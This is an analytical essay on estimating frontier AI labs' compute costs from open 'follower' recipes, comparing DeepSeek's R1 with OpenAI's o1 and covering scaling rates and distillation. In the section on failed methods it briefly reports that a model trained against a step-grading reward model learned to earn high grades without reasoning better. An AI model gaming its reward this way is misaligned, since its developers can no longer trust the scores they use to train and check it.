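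By Moonshot's measurements, the block version does as well as a standard network trained with 1.25 times the compute. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the overhead at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use. If the 1.25 doesn't already account for the training overhead, the net gain is 1.25 / 1.04, or about 1.2.

Moonshot claims in its announcement that K3 as a whole has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. That figure also includes the effects of a sparser mixture of experts and better data and training methods. If the gains multiply and the residual design contributed a factor of 1.25, the other changes together contributed a factor of 2. Outsiders can't reproduce the total gain without Moonshot's data, but two groups have tested the new components.

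In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters with ten designs on the same data. Block attention residuals lowered the best loss (prediction error) from the standard design's 2.759 to 2.715. That result came with 20 layers, and the loss rose to 2.730 with 32. The full version, which can draw on every earlier layer, kept improving as the models became deeper and narrower. Attention residuals were meant to make better use of depth, but K3's block version didn't consistently do so in these tests. K3 has about 7,000 times as many parameters, so the result may not carry over.

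The Russian company Yandex tested both components while developing an open model with 80 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports trials on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Compared with Gated DeltaNet, an earlier fixed-memory method, KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Block attention residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 and added about 3 points on MMLU-Pro. These results support Moonshot's choices but don't test the claim that KDA beats full attention.

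### Why a gain can change with scale

Yandex then ran larger trials, training four versions of its model on 2 trillion tokens each. It changed the data first, then the architecture, then training settings such as the learning rate.

| Version | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| New data | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| New data and architecture | 68.6 | 72.1 |
| New data, architecture and settings | 69.1 | 75.4 |

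The new data helped more than twice as much as the new architecture. This makes progress harder to judge from open recipes, because developers describe their architectures far more fully than their data. The small trials had shown gains from the new architecture, but they did not predict that the mathematics score would fall slightly when the architecture changed. The score rose once Yandex had changed the settings, so the old settings may have suited the new design badly.

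A gain can also shrink or grow because two methods improve at different rates as compute increases. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as A × C⁻ᵃ with the old method and B × C⁻ᵇ with the new one, where C is compute. The old method then needs G times as much compute to match the new one, where

G = (A / B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose G is 1.25 in a follower's largest experiment, and a is 0.050. If b is 0.055, a leader using 100 times the compute gets a gain of 1.25 × 100^0.1, or about 2. If b is 0.045, the leader's gain is only 0.79, so the new method wastes compute. Small experiments can easily miss a difference that small between the exponents. Moonshot says its residual design gave a consistent improvement across the model sizes it tested, which is reassuring within that range.

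A technique's measured benefit can grow or shrink with scale. Epoch AI notes that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, gave larger gains as compute grew, which helps the laboratories with the most compute. Yandex found that several ways of rewriting factual text raised scores in small experiments, but the improvement stopped being statistically significant when Yandex combined the methods or used them at a larger scale.

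Some problems appear only in large runs. Yandex used small models to predict the best learning rate for a large one, but at that rate the large model's loss suddenly shot up, which hadn't happened in the small models. A follower's recipe can therefore point a leader to a promising method, but the leader still has to run its own trials at scale.

### Parts that depend on being behind

Examples written by a stronger model are the part of a follower's recipe that a leader most clearly would not need. A leader can still fine-tune on selected answers from its own model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

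Methods that work when training starts from another company's weights can also fail, if left unchanged, when a model is trained from scratch. Yandex's previous model, from October 2025, began as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which Yandex trained further on several trillion tokens. Yandex trained its new model from scratch and reused some of its old methods. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that adding selected factual web pages and rewritten versions of them had worked well on top of Qwen. In the long training run from scratch, the expected gains didn't appear, and some factual scores were lower than in shorter runs. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of a much larger body of text. Scores improved only after it rewrote a much broader set of pages.

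It is harder to judge whether a leader would need task sets modelled on benchmarks, because models learn useful skills from them but someone else chose what to test. Yandex wrote some of its own tests from questions users had asked its assistant and its models had answered badly. A leader can do the same, provided its models are already good enough for people to bring them the tasks it wants to learn about.

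Limited hardware explains other choices. DeepSeek's H800s exchange data slowly, so V3's training software reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. A company with faster connections would have less reason to do that. Epoch AI also argues that scarce compute pushes labs toward risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a failed attempt wastes more compute in a leader's much larger runs. If so, a leader may reasonably pass over a method that works, and its absence from a closed model wouldn't prove that it doesn't work.

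### R1-Zero: a recipe without a teacher's examples

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, comes closest to testing a recipe without a teacher. DeepSeek rewarded it only for a correct result in the required format. During training, its answers grew much longer and it began to check and revise its own work. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 on some examples before RL.

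The large rise in R1-Zero's AIME score is good evidence that a leader could use this part of the recipe. But the experiment removed only one of a follower's advantages, since o1's announcement had already pointed to large-scale RL.

One doubt remains because V3's pre-training data contained AI-written text. RL strengthens things a model already does occasionally, and V3 could solve some AIME problems before RL began. If V3 learned to reason step by step from ChatGPT's answers on the web, a leader's model helped produce the behavior that RL then strengthened.

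To settle this, someone could repeat the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pre-training a model of V3's size would cost about as much as V3's pre-training did, or $5.3 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed. The doubt also affects leaders less than it seems to, because OpenAI's later models could learn from the same web pages, although OpenAI, unlike a follower, had built the models that wrote much of that text.

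The test of whether reasoning can emerge from RL without examples is harder to repeat with current base models. Yandex ends pre-training with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agentic material, and its base model solves 96.7 percent of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 attempts. RL on a model like that would provide little evidence on the question.

### What didn't work

DeepSeek's R1 paper describes two methods that failed. The first was a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right. The model being trained also learned to earn high grades without reasoning better, so the grader would have needed repeated retraining.

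The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. DeepSeek had its model split answers into parts and search among possible continuations. Because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, DeepSeek limited the search, but this left the model stuck with mediocre answers. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network that could judge unfinished answers.

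A follower already has a recipe that works, so it can largely ignore these two failures unless it was planning to try the same methods. A leader working on the next capability has no working recipe, so a list of failures is one of the few things that can shorten its search. The leader also needs to know why a method failed and at what scale. A team that stopped after DeepSeek's early trials on small models would have recorded RL as a failure. Grading individual steps may likewise be worth another try on long proofs, where there may be no final answer to check.

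Yandex gives an unusually full account of how it stopped a sudden rise in loss. It tried a penalty on the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts, and a different way of balancing the experts, but neither cured the problem. A cap on large values lowered scores, and an extra scaling step slowed training by about 5 percent. A penalty on large expert outputs finally worked. An ordinary recipe would have mentioned only that last penalty and left out the four earlier attempts.

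### Leaders learn from open recipes too

Moonshot published code for both of K3's new components, so closed laboratories can copy them as easily as they could copy DeepSeek's earlier methods. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows which of these methods are in Claude or GPT. If a closed laboratory has adopted one, the open recipe directly describes part of a frontier model.

Borrowing among open developers is easier to see. Raschka reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's KDA. Moonshot in turn replaced the MLA layers in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, with sparse attention, another DeepSeek design. For each token, those 24 layers now use a selection of up to 2,048 earlier tokens instead of all of them.

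American companies also learn from Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines, a US company, used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in developing Inkling, its open model with 975 billion parameters. Moonshot can therefore be a source of such outputs as well as a user of them. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Composer. These examples do not show that a frontier laboratory depends on Chinese models. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Lambert describes Inkling's scores as decent but short of the frontier.

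### Has an open developer ever led?

K3 led all other models on some measures. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it topped the Code Arena ranking for web pages and had the highest score, 53 percent, on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated work across business software. But other models could already build web pages and automate office work, and raising the best score on an existing test is a smaller achievement than showing a new capability. K3 may also have learned some of its tool use from Claude.

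Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Lambert recalls a Moonshot engineer telling him that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier, so the engineer seems to accept a division of labour between leaders and followers. The remark is second-hand, and Lambert also suggests that talent and computing may cost less in China.

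Open developers have a stronger claim to have led on methods. MLA was new when DeepSeek published it, and DeepSeek describes R1-Zero as the first open research to show that RL alone could teach a model to reason. OpenAI may have done the same earlier without publishing it.

An open model would be a convincing case of leadership if it had an important capability that no released closed model had and was built without closed models' outputs. It would prove that a developer could reach at least one new capability with an open recipe and no leader to follow. It wouldn't show how much it usually costs to lead, which includes the cost of failed searches.

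## How wrong is an estimate of a closed lab's costs made from an open recipe?

A closed laboratory could probably reproduce a follower's model today for no more than the follower spent, so an estimate made from the open recipe is too high for that cost. The laboratory that reached the capability first probably spent far more than the recipe suggests. For o1, the compute bill may have been between 25 and 170 times the cost of DeepSeek's final training runs.

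### Reproducing a capability today

Suppose OpenAI had wanted a second model as good as R1 in February 2025. It could have read DeepSeek's report, downloaded R1 and trained on o1's full reasoning traces, which no outsider could get. OpenAI would have had nearly all of DeepSeek's advantages and some of its own, so DeepSeek's spending was roughly an upper bound on what OpenAI would have needed to spend. The bound gets looser every year because newer methods keep lowering the cost of matching R1.

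This bound has to include DeepSeek's spending on experiments. The final runs for V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million, but a company that had the recipe would still have to test it on its own data and chips. If DeepSeek divided its budget between experiments and final runs as MiniMax or Z.ai did, the bound is $26 million to $48 million.

Even that bound can fail, because the recipe leaves out V3's data, and a company without an equally good corpus might have to spend more than DeepSeek did. Luck also matters. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among models from the same major developer, after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

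Some of that spread comes from specialised models, and some is probably noise, but a laboratory evidently can't count on repeating even its own best result. Outsiders also hear most about recipes that turned out unusually cheap. V3 became famous for its price, so another team following the same recipe might well do worse.

### Getting there first

The first lab to reach a capability has no existing model with that capability to use as a teacher, has fewer published methods to draw on, and cannot be sure its search will succeed. A follower's cost is therefore normally a lower bound on the cost of discovery.

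The main exceptions are followers that use a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes xAI's Grok 3 as an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same range of scores about a week after Grok 3, with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI's o1 had plausibly reached it months earlier, also with less compute. Treating Grok 3's compute as the minimum that o1 could have needed would have overestimated o1's compute.

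A leader can also get lucky and spend less than a follower. In the search among ten methods, one in ten successful leaders finds the answer on its first test, while a follower with hints needs more than one test on average.

The lower bound is weakest for a single added stage of training. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as the base models they were built on. R1 cost about 5 percent as much as V3, which is within that range. A leading lab that already has a good base model may therefore spend little on the final run that adds the new skill. Most of the cost of discovery comes from the experiments before that run.

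### From DeepSeek's bill to OpenAI's

An outsider can try to estimate a closed lab's costs by starting with a follower's costs and adjusting for each of the follower's advantages in turn. Here the starting figure is the $5.87 million for V3 and R1, and the target is the cost of the compute OpenAI used to develop o1, including its base model.

| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs of V3 and R1 | $5.87 million | $5.87 million | Reported GPU hours at an assumed price |
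| Add the follower's experiments | × 4.4 | × 8.1 | Estimated from MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts |
| Remove the teacher's help | × 2 | × 5 | Guess |
| Add the search already done by others | × 1.5 | × 5 | Guess |
| *Leader's development compute* | $77 million | $1.2 billion | |

The teacher's factor is a numerical interpretation of Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves "several times". The search factor comes from the invented example. In that example, the leader spent 1.5 times as much as a follower with hints if only the successful project is counted, and about 5 times as much if the leader's failures on other questions are included.

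DeepSeek measured only its GPU hours. The two guesses together contribute a factor of 3 to 25, which accounts for most of the width of the range. The calculation also assumes that experiments scale in proportion to the final run. R1-Zero suggests that DeepSeek's reasoning ability may have come very little from teacher models. In that case the teacher's factor is close to 1, and the low estimate falls to $39 million.

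It is easy to count the same money twice here. A follower that knows a capability is achievable saves money mostly *by* running fewer experiments. Denain and Wu's ratio for OpenAI, $10.40 of R&D compute per dollar of final runs, already includes its dead ends. Anyone who uses 10.4 as the experiment factor and then multiplies by the search factor has charged OpenAI twice for the same failures. Using 10.4 and dropping the search factor gives

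$5.87 million × 10.4 × (2 to 5) = $122 million to $305 million.

This version relies on one fewer guess, but it may be too low because the ratio is based on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and the research behind o1 began earlier.

### What a flattering benchmark score costs

Both versions assume that R1 really matched o1. If known questions make an open model look four months closer to the leaders than it is, as the gap between public and private benchmarks suggests, the follower's money bought a weaker model than it seems. To convert those four months into money, suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year. The follower could reach the level it appears to have reached by spending the same amount four months later, or by spending more now. The extra factor is

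error = r^(4/12).

Researchers disagree widely about r. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied over 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predict two standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95 percent interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8) = 2.8 a year. They looked only at pre-training.

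Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on one capability scale and assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its software, meaning its algorithms and data. Meta trained each of its Llama families with a single recipe, so differences within a family show the effect of compute alone. They gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The result leans heavily on 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

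MIRI used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, it drew a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average with subjective weights gives a factor of about 60. Epoch AI reviewed most of this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and its best guess is a factor of 10.

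| Source | Fall in compute per year | Range given | Error from four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1.4 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.2 times |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 2.5 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | as above | 3.9 times |

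MIRI's median deserves more trust than its average, because the average is pulled up by a few steep lines, one of which falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Epoch AI gives an example of how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because anyone had made software five times better in a month. Extrapolating it over a year would nevertheless imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million.

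In the comments on MIRI's post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Shah withdrew that objection after the author reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16 again and an average of 44. He still considered the method unreliable, but agreed that 3 is too low for catching up. They also made similar forecasts for the next year, with the author predicting a 20-fold fall and Shah a fall of about 13-fold.

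MIRI also compared two Alibaba models and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out its reasoning and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

Estimating the effect of benchmark targeting this way is somewhat circular, because all the rates except the oldest come from benchmark scores that targeting may have inflated. The formula also assumes that the follower's budget stays the same for four months. If the extra four months of progress also depended on larger training runs, the error is bigger. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Including that growth multiplies each error in the table by 5^(4/12) = 1.7, so 1.4 becomes 2.4 and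 3.9 becomes 6.7.

### Why catching up and leading can have different rates

The rates above measure two different things: how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls, and how much better a leader can do with the same compute as software improves. The first rate can be higher because a follower can learn from the model it is trying to match. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. That roughly thirtyfold saving does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

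A leading lab can't use this saving to advance the frontier. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ operations to train, distillation might reproduce it with a fraction of that, but spending the full 10²⁵ on distillation wouldn't produce a better one. Savings in running costs may also depend on having a frontier model to distill, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of them to distilling ever-better frontier models into small ones.

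Data from Mertens and colleagues show the two kinds of progress separately. Among the major developers, the least compute needed to reach a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell fiftyfold in about two years. Over the same period, the best score rose a lot, but the compute used for the best model grew almost 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the earliest top model's performance to compute, and 88 percent of the latest one's.

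Progress can also be faster at the frontier, since some methods help more at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measured to the Transformer and a later change in the balance between model size and data. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸. A follower that trains at a smaller scale would gain less from such methods.

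The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older method used as the baseline. According to a summary of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another.

Outsiders can use a catch-up rate to estimate how far a follower's costs fall below a leader's, but they should never assume that the leader's next advance will get cheaper at the same rate. Catch-up rates such as MIRI's already include the benefit of teacher models, so anyone who uses one to work back from R1's cost to o1's should leave out the separate factor for distillation.

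### R1 against o1

Epoch AI's compute estimates provide a check on the worked estimate. They are about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, including V3, and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as many. The o1 figure is imprecise because Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, the presumed base model, is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and its range for post-training is another 1 to 30 percent. Together, these give o1 a range of 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.5 to 16 times R1's total.

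The teacher's help explains a factor of 2 to 5 of the tenfold difference in compute, and the passage of time can explain the rest. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, it falls by a factor of 6^(7/12) = 2.8 in seven months. Multiplying this by 2 to 5 for the teacher gives a ratio of between 6 and 14, so DeepSeek could have trained R1 with a tenth of o1's compute without being unusually efficient for its date.

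The ratio can also replace the guess about teachers in the cost estimate:

$5.87 million × 10 × 10.4 = $610 million.

Ratios from 2.5 to 16 give a cost of about $150 million to $1 billion. OpenAI may have paid more per operation than DeepSeek, because DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in a low-precision format that lets a chip do about 50% more operations per hour. The best estimate from this evidence is hundreds of millions of dollars. Second Thoughts made a similar guess in January 2025.

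In a Bloomberg interview in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised DeepSeek's team but said, "I don't think they figured out something way more efficient than we figured out" (quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman calls DeepSeek AI "impressive"*). He had a financial reason to say so, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and depended on investors who believed in its lead.

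He may still have been right. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o mini, the small model OpenAI released in July 2024, took 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations to train. If OpenAI built o1-mini on it, o1-mini took about as much compute as R1, give or take a factor of four. In September 2024, o1-mini solved 21 of the 30 AIME problems; four months later, R1 averaged about 24. So OpenAI could get fairly close to R1 on one mathematics test with a similar amount of compute, although o1-mini probably had a larger OpenAI model as its teacher.

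DeepSeek doesn't look exceptional in the MMLU-Pro data either. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft. Those factors include any efficiency gained from teacher models. Much of the efficiency of Microsoft's Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as a leading example of training on synthetic data, may come from that source.

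### Can followers make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that a follower's advantages are large enough for a laboratory with a tenth of a leader's compute to keep up. It sees no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find new methods faster, and it doubts that copying and distillation make up the difference. It doesn't rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this. As a rough guide to how much firms gain from each other's research, it also cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms in its field raise their R&D by 10 percent. This finding is only loosely relevant, since market value doesn't measure compute.

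The measured lags mostly support Epoch AI. If frontier compute grows 5 times a year and software improves 6 times, leaders' effective compute grows 30 times a year. A laboratory with the same software and a tenth of the compute would then be behind by

ln 10 / ln 30 = 0.68 years, or about eight months.

Open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, about what a tenfold compute gap would produce if followers had no advantage. On public benchmarks the lag is 4 to 6 months. At a growth rate of 30 times a year, a five-month lag corresponds to a gap of 30^(5/12) = 4.1 times, so followers would have made up a factor of about 2.4 of the tenfold gap. This is a rough check, because both growth rates are uncertain and the leading open developers don't all have exactly a tenth of the leaders' compute.

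The best theoretical case against Epoch AI is that the gap itself may stop mattering. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a published scaling law for pre-training,

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where L is the model's prediction error and C is its compute. Because each further increase in compute helps less, the benefit of having ten times as much shrinks as everyone scales up. With 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, the two models' errors differ by 0.061. With 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, they differ by only 0.030. Gundlach and colleagues argue that even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage.

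Whether a shrinking difference in prediction error matters depends on how one measures ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that benchmark accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so weaker models must eventually close the gap on any test. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that this length grows in proportion to e^(3.69 × C), where C is again a model's capability score. In their model, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 points of capability, which multiplies the length of feasible tasks by about 4.2 at every scale.

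Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds once models learn from RL and synthetic data instead of a fixed body of human text. Leading labs now spend more and more on these methods.

A more practical objection is that models vary widely in efficiency. According to Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute would raise a model from 50 to 69 percent on MMLU-Pro. But if two models from one company can differ in efficiency by a factor of 41, a good team could make up a tenfold gap in compute by training an unusually efficient model. This happens below the frontier. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance to compute, and they expect developers without enough of it to fall behind.

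Cloutier and colleagues' shrinking catch-up times, the strongest evidence from actual releases, show that followers can match a particular leading model within five or six months. But if the compute needed falls 16 times a year, a tenfold gap to any fixed model closes in ten months even if the follower never gets more compute. By then the leader will have a better model. So Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right for followers trying to stay level with the frontier, but a follower that only wants last year's capabilities can manage with far less than a tenth of the compute.

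### Direction and size of each error

The table shows what happens when an outsider takes the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 as an estimate of each cost.

| Quantity estimated | Direction of the error | Rough size | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed laboratory's final run to reproduce R1 today | Too high | Severalfold, growing every year | Good reasons, little direct data |
| A follower's final run to match the leader fully | Too low | 1.4 to 3.9 times, or up to about 7 if budgets also grow | Lag measured, yearly rates very uncertain |
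| The leader's original final run | Too low | About 10 times for o1 (2.5 to 16) | Speculative compute estimate |
| The leader's compute for developing the capability, with experiments | Too low | 25 to 170 times for o1 | Reported GPU hours multiplied by estimates |
| All of the leader's R&D compute in a year | Far too low | About 850 times for OpenAI in 2024 | Press reports of OpenAI's figures, partly projections |
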